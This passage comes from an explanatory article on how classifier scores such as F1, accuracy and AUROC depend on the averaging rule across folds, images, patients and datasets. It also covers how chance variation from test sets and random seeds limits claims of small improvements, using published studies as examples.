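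As a replacement, Powers recommends "informedness", which is recall plus specificity minus 1. The program that always answers "noun" has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its informedness is 0. Informedness is the same whichever class is treated as positive. With two classes, it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so readers can calculate it from a reported balanced accuracy.

Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. The "water" example depends on treating the common class as positive. If "verb" is the positive class, the same program has an F1 of 0, and the averaged F1 over both classes is 0.47. Averaged F1 also treats every class as positive once, so it does not ignore the correct answers for any class. But Powers is right that F1 for one class means little without a baseline. According to Christen and colleagues, a program that labels everything positive has an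 F1 of 0.67 when half of the images are positive and 0.33 when a fifth are. An F1 of 0.70 on a balanced test set is therefore hardly better than labeling every image positive.

The objection about shifting weights is much weaker when researchers use F1 only to rank classifiers on one test set. Christen and colleagues themselves recommend a transformed version, F*, which equals F1 / (2 − F1), or TP / (TP + FP + FN). It is the share of true positives among all cases that are positive or were predicted positive, and it is 0.625 for each of the three classifiers above. F* always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1, so ranking by F1 is equivalent to ranking by a simple proportion that means the same thing for every classifier. That proportion may not suit every problem, since it counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

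F1 also reflects the share of alarms that are false, which informedness does not. The earlier classifier with a recall and specificity of 0.90 has an informedness of 0.80 at any prevalence, but its F1 falls to 0.15 at a prevalence of 1%, where 92% of its alarms are false. This matters to a user who has to check every alarm for a rare disease or a rare type of land cover. Powers concedes that F1 is "not unreasonable" when only one class matters. It is probably sensible to keep F1 for such problems and for comparison with earlier papers, and to report precision and recall next to it. When all classes matter, balanced accuracy and plain accuracy together are easier to interpret, which is close to what Opitz recommends.

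### What a metric statement must contain

A reader can reproduce a score only if the paper settles each of the choices above. For a metric computed from a confusion matrix, the statement needs:

- the formula, written out, including the order in which the researchers averaged and combined the values
- the rule that turned the classifier's outputs into predictions: the highest score, a threshold with its value, or the top *k* classes
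- the positive class, if the score covers only one
- the list of classes in the average, and any images left out
- the value given to undefined precision, recall or F1
- the software function with its version and settings

For the example matrix, the statement could read: "Averaged F1 is the unweighted mean of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) over classes A, B and C, computed on all 160 test images. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. A class with no images and no predictions gets an F1 of 0." Only 0.746 fits this description. Giving the software's name and version would also let a reader check the calculation.

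If a paper includes its confusion matrix, readers can calculate all five scores in the first comparison, including any the paper does not report. Top-5 accuracy and AUROC cannot be calculated from the matrix because they depend on the classifier's scores for each image, which it does not contain.

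## Averaging over folds, images and patients

Many experiments produce several confusion matrices instead of one. Cross-validation gives one per fold, a medical study can fill one per patient, and a paper that tests a classifier on five datasets has five. Researchers who want a single score have two ways to get it, which Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, call "mean of scores" and "score of means":

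- mean of scores: compute the metric on each confusion matrix, then average the results
- score of means: average the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) over the matrices, then compute the metric once

A score of means equals the metric computed on the pooled counts, because averaging divides all four counts by the same number, which does not change the metric.

If the folds are equal in size, averaging accuracy over folds gives the same result as pooling all the test images. Suppose each of *k* folds has *n* test images, and the classifier gets *c*₁, *c*₂, … *c*ₖ of them right. Because every fold has the same denominator, the mean of the fold accuracies, (*c*₁/*n* + … + *c*ₖ/*n*) / *k*, equals the pooled accuracy, (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ) / (*kn*).

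The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, depends on the classifier's mistakes, so it can differ between folds of equal size. The pooled F1 is the average of the folds' F1 scores weighted by these denominators, so a fold with many false positives gets more weight.

Folds often differ in size when researchers keep each patient's images together, and accuracy then also depends on whether they average the fold scores or pool the images. If a classifier gets 180 of 200 images right in one fold and 60 of 100 in another, the mean of the fold accuracies is 75% and the pooled accuracy is 80%.

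### One cross-validation, three F-measures

Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, show how far the results can diverge. They trained a support vector machine to find the articles on one topic among 1,504 news texts, only 15 of which were positive. They used four stratified folds, so each fold had nearly the same number of positives. F-measure here means F1.

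| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |

These predictions have three F-measures:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Pool the counts (14 true positives, 19 false positives, 1 false negative), then compute F | 58% |
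| Compute F in each fold, then average | 69% |
| Average precision (60%) and recall (94%) over the folds, then combine them | 73% |

Most of the disagreement comes from fold 3, which has 13 false alarms. Fold 3 has 44% of the weight in the pooled F-measure but 25% in the average of the four folds' F-measures. Averaging precision across folds before computing the F-measure hides these false alarms further, because fold 1's perfect precision offsets fold 3's 24%. Accuracy is 98.7% whether averaged or pooled.

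In another of their examples, each of four folds had four positives, and the classifier found 2, 0, 4 and 4 of them with no false alarms. Precision is undefined in the second fold, where the classifier predicted no positives. If the software sets that fold's F-measure to 0, the average F-measure is 67%. If it skips the fold, the average rises to 89%, although the classifier missed every positive in it. Computing the F-measure from the pooled counts gives 77% and needs no special rule for that fold.

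### Which F-measure is closest to the truth

To find out which calculation is most accurate, Forman and Scholz simulated a classifier whose true F-measure they knew. In the main simulation, its precision and recall were both 80%. They distributed 1,000 cases over ten folds, drew the numbers of true and false positives at random for each fold, and computed the F-measure in five ways: the three above, plus versions of the two averaging methods that skip undefined folds. They repeated this a million times, with between 1% and 25% of the cases positive.

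Only the pooled F-measure was almost unbiased. When positives were very rare, averages were too low if they set undefined folds to zero and too high if they skipped them. At 5% positives, fewer folds had undefined precision, but computing the F-measure from averaged precision and recall still overestimated it by more than 1%. The pooled F-measure also varied least between repetitions once at least 5% of the cases were positive.

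Averaging per-fold F1 scores is misleading because chance differences between folds lower the average. Missing one more positive lowers F1 by more than finding one more raises it. Suppose each fold has four positives and the classifier produces no false positives. Finding 2, 3 or 4 of the positives gives an F1 of 0.67, 0.86 or 1. Two folds with 2 and 4 hits average 0.83, while two folds with 3 hits each average 0.86, although both pairs total six hits.

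Forman and Scholz recommend computing the F-measure from counts pooled across folds. They warn that the common method of averaging the F-measure over folds penalises classifiers that occasionally predict no positives in a fold, and so favours those that raise more false alarms.

Varoquaux (2019) argues against pooling as a general rule in *Why is cross_val_predict discouraged?*, a message to the scikit-learn mailing list. Cross-validation, on this view, estimates an average over both training sets and test images, so researchers should average within each fold first and then across folds. Forman and Scholz's simulation cannot settle this, because it gave every fold the same underlying classifier and so left out the differences between trained models. But Varoquaux's argument fits metrics that are averages over images, such as accuracy. F1 is not an average over images, so it cannot be computed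 by averaging within each fold.

Fazekas and Kovács find no consensus on which method is better. They note that a mean of scores also gives a score for each fold, which researchers can use for confidence intervals and statistical tests. In their example, with about 100 positives and 200 negatives in each of five folds, F1 is 0.744 by the mean of scores and 0.743 by the score of means. The choice matters mainly when folds contain few positives or differ widely. For F1 on rare classes, the evidence favours pooling.

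### AUROC across folds

AUROC measures how often a classifier scores a positive example above a negative one. Researchers either calculate it in each fold and average the results, or merge the scores from all folds and calculate it once.

The merged AUROC also compares positives from one fold with negatives from another, although different trained models scored them. Suppose one model gives the two positives in its test fold 0.9 and 0.8 and the two negatives 0.7 and 0.6. A second model gives the positives in its fold 0.4 and 0.3 and the negatives 0.2 and 0.1. Each model ranks its own fold perfectly, so the average AUROC is 1. In the merged list, the second model's positives rank below the first model's negatives, so 12 of the 16 positive-negative pairs are in the right order and the merged AUROC is 0.75.

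On a news topic with 38 positives, Forman and Scholz found AUROCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87% in the four folds, an average of 92%, but merging the folds' scores before computing AUROC gave 80%. Merging penalises classifiers whose scores are not on a common scale across folds, even though researchers who report AUROC usually care only about ranking. Forman and Scholz therefore recommend the average, unless the study also aims to test whether scores are comparable across folds.

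Averaging over folds also has a weakness when the folds are tiny. In *Domain-Adaptive Transfer Learning for HPV Lesion Classification in Whole Slide Images* (2026), each test fold contains only three or four patients. A fold with two positive and two negative patients has four pairs to rank, so without ties its AUROC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A fold without positive patients has no AUROC. Merging the folds may then be the only practical choice, and the paper needs to report it.

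Forman and Scholz worked with texts, but their arithmetic also applies to images because the formulas use only counts and scores. A fold with four true positives, 13 false positives and no misses has an F1 of 38% whether it contains articles or radiographs. The conditions that cause trouble are also common in image research. For example, the 102 patients in the duodenal study by Syed and colleagues make ten folds of about ten patients each, divided among three classes.

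Stratification helps, but it is not always possible when images have several labels, and keeping each patient's images in one fold makes it harder. If 20 positives fall at random into ten equal folds of 1,000 images, there is a more than 75% chance that at least one fold has no positives.

### Tiles, images and patients

Test results also fall into groups when a patient has several images or an image has several tiles. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, notes that what counts as a true positive depends on whether the unit is a pixel, a region, a scan or a patient.

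Suppose a classifier looks for a disease in 60 images of four patients:

| Patient | True state | Images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | diseased | 40 | 38 |
| B | diseased | 5 | 1 |
| C | healthy | 10 | 9 |
| D | healthy | 5 | 3 |

The same 60 predictions support four sets of scores:

| What counts | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image, equally | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
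| Each patient's share of correct images, averaged | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| One prediction per patient, by majority of images | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| One prediction per patient, positive if any image is | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

If one patient supplies two thirds of the images, per-image accuracy mostly reflects how well the classifier handles that patient. Averaging each patient's share of correctly classified images gives all patients equal weight, but it doesn't measure how many patients were diagnosed correctly. *An End-to-End CRSwNP Prediction with Multichannel ResNet on Computed Tomography*, a study of nasal polyps, reports this average as a "patient recognition rate" of 0.976, which a reader could easily mistake for the proportion of patients diagnosed correctly.

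A true patient-level score needs a rule for combining a patient's several outputs into one. Calling a patient positive if any image is positive raises recall and lowers specificity. If a classifier has a specificity of 0.90 per image and its errors are independent, a healthy patient with eight images has only a 43% chance (0.9 to the power of 8) of being correctly called negative. *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening, Triage, Diagnosis* (Somerville, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-screening system for newborns that found 76.7% of diseased video frames but 93.3% of diseased patients. The paper interprets patient-level recall alongside the combination rule, the specificity and the likely number of referrals.

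The same classifier can score higher or lower per patient than per image. In *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography*, Antonijevic and Vidakovic (2026) tested a classifier on 1,880 breast images of 308 patients, with all images of a patient in the same fold. They averaged each patient's image scores to get one score per patient.

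| Task | AUROC per image | AUROC per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or malignant | 0.806 | 0.834 |
| Normal or abnormal (benign or malignant) | 0.698 | 0.648 |
| Benign or malignant | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Normal or benign | 0.566 | 0.598 |

They attribute the gain in telling normal from malignant to images in which the tumour is barely visible. When images are scored individually, each of these counts as a separate error, but averaging over each patient's images lets the clearer ones make up for them.

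They do not explain the drop on the normal-or-abnormal task, but their labelling rule may explain it. A patient counts as abnormal if any of her images does, and 184 of the 308 patients had different diagnoses for their two breasts. Averaging in the images of a healthy breast lowers the score of a patient labelled abnormal. Using the highest single-image score would suit that label better. They tested this rule too, but on the benign-or-malignant task it gave 0.690 instead of 0.708, a small difference for a test of this size.

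*Prediction of hormone receptor status in breast cancer brain metastases* reports a much larger drop. For HER2, a receptor that some tumours carry, AUROC fell from 0.876 per lesion to 0.710 per patient. The paper calls this an expected statistical effect of going from about 2,568 lesions to 217 patients and of averaging the probabilities. This explanation is not convincing, since a smaller sample makes an AUROC less certain but does not push it down, and the mammography scores rose on two tasks after the same kind of averaging. The drop may instead have occurred because the network did better on patients with many lesions, who dominate the per-lesion figure.

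Some papers mix patient-level and image-level metrics. *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) computes AUROC per patient but macro F1, recall and specificity per image. The paper states this clearly, but anyone copying its scores into a comparison table could easily lose the distinction.

### Small targets and empty images

The same choice arises when a classifier labels every pixel of an image, as in mapping buildings from a satellite picture. Researchers often score such maps by intersection over union (IoU), which is TP / (TP + FP + FN) counted in pixels. *From Formulas to Protocols* (Pang and Zhao, 2026) scored artificial predictions for 300 images. One type of prediction had an IoU of 0.700 when averaged over images and 0.970 when all pixels were pooled.

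Much of that gap comes from 60 images that contained no target. The classifier correctly marked nothing in them, which makes the IoU zero divided by zero, and the baseline protocol set it to 0. Leaving these images out raises the average to 0.875, and counting them as perfect raises it to 0.900. The rest of the gap comes from large targets, which dominate the pooled count. Predictions that left out small targets scored 0.552 when averaged over images and 0.936 when pooled, so pooling could nearly hide this flaw.

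### Averages over datasets

A classifier's average over several datasets also depends on whether a paper averages the dataset scores or pools the images. Suppose classifier X gets 95% on a dataset of 10,000 images and 70% on one of 500, while Y gets 94% and 80%. Averaging the two scores gives 82.5% for X and 87% for Y. Pooling all 10,500 images gives 93.8% for X and 93.3% for Y, which reverses the order.

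Neither average across datasets has a clear meaning. Folds are samples from one collection, but Fazekas and Kovács point out that a handful of datasets usually does not represent any well-defined population of problems. Separate scores for each dataset are more useful than either average.

### What software does by default

The default differs between programs:

| Software | What it does with several folds or batches |
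|---|---|
| scikit-learn, *cross_val_score* | returns one score per fold, for the user to average |
| H2O | combines the predictions from all folds and scores them once |
| WEKA 3.6.1, Explorer | pools the counts for F1 and merges the scores for AUROC |
| WEKA 3.6.1, Experimenter | averages F1 and AUROC over the folds |
| TorchMetrics | accumulates results over batches and computes the metric at the end |

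Scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide defines the result of cross-validation as the average over folds. The library can also pool the predictions from all folds, but according to its *cross_val_predict* page, scoring them together can give a different result unless the folds are equal in size and the metric is an average over images. The machine-learning platform H2O scores the pooled predictions by default, and according to its *Cross-Validation* page, the resulting AUROC can differ significantly from the fold average. Forman and Scholz found that two parts of version 3.6.1 of WEKA, an older toolkit, used different rules to combine folds.

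Averaging over batches, the groups of images that a program loads at one time, can also distort scores. TorchMetrics handles batches correctly if researchers pass the metric itself to the logging function. Lightning AI's *TorchMetrics in PyTorch Lightning* says that a common mistake is to pass the value for the current batch instead. An F1 averaged over such values would depend on the batch size, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

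### The rule to state

Forman and Scholz informally surveyed dozens of articles and found that most did not say how they had computed F-measure or AUROC across folds. Two sentences are enough to explain this: "We averaged the probabilities of each patient's images and called the patient positive above 0.5. F1 comes from the patient counts summed over five folds, and AUROC is the unweighted mean of the five fold values." Researchers should also state how they treated undefined scores for a fold, image or patient, as they should for a class. A table of each fold's confusion matrix, counted in patients, would let readers calculate F1 either from the summed counts or as the mean of the fold scores.

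## Score differences too small to tell from chance

Two papers can use the same images, split, formula and averaging rule and still report different scores by chance. A test set is a sample, so a classifier scores a little higher or lower on it than it would on all images of that kind. Training also involves random choices, so a second run of the same program produces a different network with a different score.

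### The margin of error of an accuracy

Suppose a classifier has a probability *p* of labelling any new image correctly. On *n* independent test images, the number of correct answers varies like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin, with a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is that number divided by *n*, so its standard deviation, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of test sets would give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. Researchers don't know *p*, so they use the measured accuracy instead:

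95% interval = accuracy ± 1.96 · √(accuracy · (1 − accuracy) / *n*)

An accuracy of 90% on 500 images has a standard error of √(0.9 · 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, which gives a 95% margin of error of ±2.6 points.

| Test images | Margin at 90% accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 84.1% to 95.9% |
| 500 | ±2.6 points | 87.4% to 92.6% |
| 4,000 | ±0.9 points | 89.1% to 90.9% |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | 89.4% to 90.6% |
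| 50,000 | ±0.3 points | 89.7% to 90.3% |

In the BACH competition on breast tissue, the best entry scored 0.87 on 100 hidden images, which gives a 95% margin of error of ±6.6 points. The eighth-placed entry scored 0.81, which is within that margin. Halving the margin would take four times as many images.

For recall, *n* is the number of positive images. The hypothetical celiac classifier found 16 of 20 diseased slides, a recall of 0.80. The formula above is inaccurate for so few slides. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small counts, gives an interval from 0.58 to 0.92.

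If classifiers in two papers each score about 90% accuracy on separate sets of 500 images, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is ±3.7 points. This margin covers only the chance variation from drawing images from one source, not leakage, wrong labels or images from a different hospital.

### Two classifiers on the same test images

When two classifiers answer the same questions, much of that luck cancels out, because an unusually hard test set lowers both scores. Suppose model A gets 450 of 500 images right (90%) and model B gets 455 right (91%). Their predictions might compare like this:

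| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 440 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 35 |

The 475 images on which both models are right or both are wrong do not help to decide which is better. Of the other 25, only B is right on 15 and only A is right on 10. If the models were equally good, each of these disagreements would be a fair coin toss. By the exact McNemar test, 25 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 10, in either direction, 42% of the time (p = 0.42), so the one-point gain is weak evidence that B is better.

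The paired comparison is still more precise than one based on the two accuracies alone. The margin for the one-point difference is ±2.0 points with the table above, but ±3.6 points if a reader treats the two scores as independent. On 4,000 images with the same share of disagreements, B alone would be correct on 120 and A alone on 80, and p would be about 0.006. The margin from the two accuracies alone would be ±1.3 points, which is larger than the one-point gain.

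Readers cannot build the table that McNemar's test needs from published accuracies. If one model makes 50 errors and another makes 45, the number of images that only one of them gets wrong could be as low as 5 or as high as 95, and p could range from 0.06 to 0.68. Publishing each model's predicted class for every test image would let readers run the test, and later papers could reuse those predictions. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of fine-tuned image classifiers, could not use McNemar's test to compare two training pipelines that shared a test set of bird photographs, because the earlier pipeline had saved only total scores.

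Researchers can detect very small gains by rerunning earlier methods on the same images. *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision–Language Models* (2026) does this on 11 datasets. Its gain of 0.4 points on Food101, a collection of food photographs, was statistically significant in an exact McNemar test, even after correction for 11 tests.

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, but a paper usually makes a claim about two ways of training them. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), on leukemia images, averages the scores of its deep networks over three training runs but computes its statistical tests on only one. A significant result could therefore depend on which run the researchers picked.

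### What changes when the same network is trained again

Training usually starts from partly random weights, shows the images in random order, and flips or crops them at random. Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Comparison*, measured the effect of this randomness on fine-grained classification (telling apart similar classes such as bird species or car models). They trained ten ResNet-50 networks on each of five datasets (aircraft, cars, dogs and two of birds), using the same initial ImageNet weights and training procedure for all of them.

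Accuracy on individual classes varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of a class's accuracy across the ten runs averaged 4.0 points on CUB, a collection of 200 bird species, and 2.6 points on the cars. In NABirds, which has 555 classes, one network was 35% more accurate than another on the same class. This is partly because each class has few test images, so a few changed answers change its accuracy substantially. A single run is therefore weak evidence of an improvement on one rare species.

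Gwilliam and colleagues also report an "overall deviation" of just under 10 points for cars and nearly 20 for NABirds. This figure describes how much accuracy differs from class to class. The overall accuracy of the ten networks varied far less.

Overall accuracy varied enough between runs to reverse comparisons. On both CUB and the cars dataset, networks trained with the optimizer Adadelta (a rule for adjusting weights) had a higher average accuracy than networks trained with Adam, but the best Adam run beat the Adadelta average. A paper that reported its best of ten runs would therefore appear to beat a better method for which only an average was reported. More accurate methods did not reliably vary less. When several leading methods were each run five times on CUB, DCL and WS-DAN scored high but varied widely, while the second-best method and the worst one hardly varied.

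In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) tested many more random seeds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, while the ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights, with only the last layer initialized randomly.

| Training | Runs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30 seconds | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 89.01% to 90.83% |
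| CIFAR-10, one minute | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 90.14% to 91.41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 75.25% to 75.69% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 | 76.63% to 77.09% |

If two groups each trained the one-minute CIFAR-10 network once, their scores would differ by more than half a point about one time in 13. Picard points out that researchers can also select a lucky seed accidentally, because each time they adjust a model, then train and test it, they get a new score that depends partly on chance.

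The spread is much larger when the training set is small. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports 80 runs of a ResNet-50 on a small collection of object images, with a mean accuracy of 58% and a standard deviation of 3 points. *Overcoming Labelled Data Scarcity for Defect Classification in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2025) reports standard deviations of up to 11% over 50 runs for its least stable model.

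### Lucky seeds and lucky test images

A network that scores half a point above others trained the same way may be better in general, or it may only suit those particular test images. Jordan (2023) tested this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. Their test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. When Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves, the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average of all runs by only 0.02 points on the second. Jordan estimates that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images varies by only about 0.03 points.

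Scores vary between runs because some images are close calls. In CIFAR-10, 36% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 61% classified another correctly, and a network's success on one was almost unrelated to its success on the other. Each doubtful image is therefore like a separate coin toss in each run, and the total score varies by chance. For two-class problems, Jordan shows that the variance between runs is approximately the error rate divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of test images. This holds if the runs are well calibrated as a group, meaning that among images that 30% of the runs classify as cats, about 30% are cats.

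With an error rate of 10% and 500 test images, the formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.1 / 1000), or one percentage point. Two runs of the same program would then often differ by a point or more, even though neither network is really better. A larger test set reduces both this variation and the ordinary margin of error.

Jordan also found exceptions. The networks differed more in true accuracy when the test images differed in kind from the training images. Across 1,000 ResNet-18 networks, the estimated variation was 0.03 points on images like ImageNet's and 0.26 points on sketches of the same classes. Some unstable forms of fine-tuning also produce networks that truly differ in quality. A classifier tested at a new hospital may fall under the first exception, so one run is weaker evidence about a training method there.

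### Why three runs settle little

Many papers now report a mean and standard deviation over three runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation and are too few for some tests to reach significance. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* notes that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results, cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs, however large the effect.

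*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) has the same limit. It compares small improvements on CIFAR-10 and other tasks over three seeds. An ordinary unpaired t-test often gave a small p-value, sometimes below 0.01, while the paired permutation test the paper recommends gave about 0.24 throughout. The paper presents this as useful caution, but with three seeds the test could not have found any improvement significant at the 0.05 level. Three paired differences have only eight possible combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8. A p-value below 0.05 needs at least six pairs (2/64, or 0.03).

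*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) reports mean accuracies between 85.13% and 85.27% for three versions of its method on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of ImageNet classes. The 95% intervals for the differences between them extended 0.7 to 1.8 points on either side. The paper concludes that the means are close but does not claim that the versions perform equally well, and three runs would not support a stronger conclusion.

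### Claimed gains in medical imaging

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined how often published gains could be due to chance. They reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 covered classification and 221 covered segmentation, which means outlining structures in an image. More than 80% put the best result in bold to mark it as superior, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for significance. The median classification test set had 500 images, and the median gain in accuracy over the second-ranked method was 0.01, or one percentage point.

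Those medians match the invented example of models A and B. A one-point gain on 500 images means five more correct answers. Even if B corrected five of A's errors and made no new ones, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.06, so no pattern of predictions could make this gain significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

Christodoulou and colleagues used a Bayesian method to estimate a "probability of false claims", the probability that the second-ranked method is truly at least as good as the first, given the reported results. They needed to know how many images each method alone classified correctly, which papers almost never report. They therefore assumed a value for the "congruence", the share of images that both methods classified correctly, and subtracted it from each accuracy. They used the resulting counts to update a prior that favoured neither method, then drew many random pairs of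 true accuracies from the updated distribution. Their estimate is the share of draws in which the second method did at least as well as the first. It cannot exceed 50%, because the first method scored higher.

They could apply this to the 43 of 126 classification papers that had a separate test set, stated its size and gave accuracies for at least two methods. The probability was above 5% in 86% of these papers and above 30% in 58%. It was above 5% in 53% of 131 segmentation papers, even though their median test set had only 62 images. Christodoulou and colleagues explain that an outline gives information about every pixel, while a class label is only right or wrong.

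The weak point is the assumed congruence, the share of images that both methods classify correctly. The researchers measured it with five network designs on 12 medical tasks and used the median, 0.67, for every paper. But if one method is right on 90% of images and another on 91%, both must be right on at least 81%. In such cases the researchers raised the value to the nearest possible one, here 0.81, which implies that the two methods never misclassify the same image. Similar networks usually share many mistakes, so this value is probably too low. The assumed value can also be too high. For two methods at 70% and 71%, a congruence of 0.67 implies that they are right or wrong together on 93% of images.

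Their formula gives these results for a gain from 90% to 91% on 500 images:

| Images both methods get right | Disagreements (better method's wins first) | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 5 to 0 | 2% |
| 440 | 15 to 10 | 16% |
| 427 | 28 to 23 | 24% |
| 405 | 50 to 45 | 30% |

Christodoulou and colleagues' rule would select the last row, but the third is probably more realistic. According to research that Jordan cites, two training runs of the same network disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong, which would be about 50 here. The choice of row changes the estimate, but the probability stays above 5% unless the two methods disagree on seven images or fewer. So the doubt about congruence makes the exact percentages less certain, but typical gains are still too small to tell from chance on typical test sets. Christodoulou and colleagues reached the same conclusion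 when they repeated the analysis with lower and higher congruence values.

A paper with a false-claim probability of 10% probably does describe a better method, but its test set is too small to be confident of that. The 86% is therefore not the share of new methods that are no better than the old ones. The 43 papers may differ from those that reported only AUROC or used only cross-validation. The method counts only the error from sampling test images. Random seeds, unequal tuning, leakage and several images per patient would all make the claims less certain. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that showing a one-point gain in accuracy needs a test set at least eight times larger than the median, or about 4,000 images.

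### Counting slides instead of pixels

All the formulas above assume that test images are independent. Images of the same patient are not, because a classifier that misclassifies one will often misclassify the others. Suppose a test set has 500 images, 10 from each of 50 patients, and the correlation between a classifier's errors on two images of the same patient is 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (10 − 1) · 0.5 = 5.5. The test set then holds as much information as 91 independent images, and the margin at 90% accuracy is ±6.2 points instead of ±2.6.

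Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) show an extreme case in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*. They rebuilt a published program that marks defects on pathology slides, such as blurred areas, folds and pen marks, and tested it on 24 slides. Researchers score such programs by pixel, and a simple proportion measured on a million independent pixels would have a margin of error of at most a tenth of a percentage point. But pixels from one slide share its stain, focus and tissue, so Moutselos and Maglogiannis counted each slide as one independent observation.

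The program's F1 on the 24 test slides was 0.688, with a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.84. The interval comes from a bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing new test sets. Each repetition draws 24 slides at random from the original 24, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, but keeps the original mix of 13 slides with defects and 11 without. It then adds up the pixel counts of the drawn slides and computes F1. The middle 95% of the results from 20,000 repetitions form the interval.

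The interval is so wide because four of the 24 slides held 70% of the marked pixels that counted towards the score. The Kish effective sample size (the square of the sum of the slides' weights, divided by the sum of their squared weights) was 6.2, so the 24 slides gave about as much information as six equally weighted ones.

The comparison between two versions of the program was much more precise because the researchers scored both on the same sample of slides in each of the 20,000 rounds, so the difficulty of the slides largely cancelled out. An extra training objective raised F1 by 0.016 (interval 0.004 to 0.034), and by 0.019 when they retrained the network with another seed. Two runs of the same version differed by only 0.0035.

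Pairing helped much less in the comparison with GrandQC, a different kind of program. GrandQC scored about 0.06 higher, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.07 to 0.21 because GrandQC did far better on some slides and far worse on others. The original publication had ranked the rebuilt method above GrandQC, 0.784 to 0.762, on the same 24 slides. We cannot tell from these slides which method is better. The interval is rough because there are so few slides, and the study covers only one benchmark, but the original lead of 0.022 is small compared with any plausible margin of error.

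When an image holds several items to classify or locate, the unit to resample is the image. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) tested programs on 984 marked findings in 880 radiographs and resampled the radiographs, because findings in one image share the same input and network output. In studies of patients, the unit to resample is the patient, even if the score counts images.

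### The cost of repeated training

Developers of large models object that they cannot afford to train them several times. The objection is strongest for language models. *SPICE* (2026), which covers training language models across many machines, uses one seed per configuration and spends the rest of its budget on tuning. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) calls repeats "prohibitively expensive" for a model with 772 million parameters and instead measures the variation on a model with 125 million. On the smaller model, the gaps between its main method and two competitors were several times larger than the standard deviation over three seeds.

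*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeats only the last tenth of training instead of the whole run. Its average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three repeats, which probably underestimates the variation between full runs because the repeats shared the first 90% of training.

Evidence is mixed on whether small models can stand in for large ones when measuring how much scores vary between runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, and found mostly consistent behaviour with some outlier runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), however, fine-tuned a model of 35 billion parameters three times and found a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The best and worst runs differed by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change in the study. The paper estimates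 that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40 runs per condition. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Most image classifiers take far less compute to train. Picard fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, at about two hours per run on one graphics processor, or about 100 hours in total. Tuning takes much more compute than repeating a run, because each search for good settings can require hundreds of training runs.

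Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tested a compromise on five tasks, including CIFAR-10. They searched for hyperparameters once and then trained 100 times with those settings, which took 21 hours. The ideal method, which repeats the search for every measurement, took 1,070 hours for 100 measurements.

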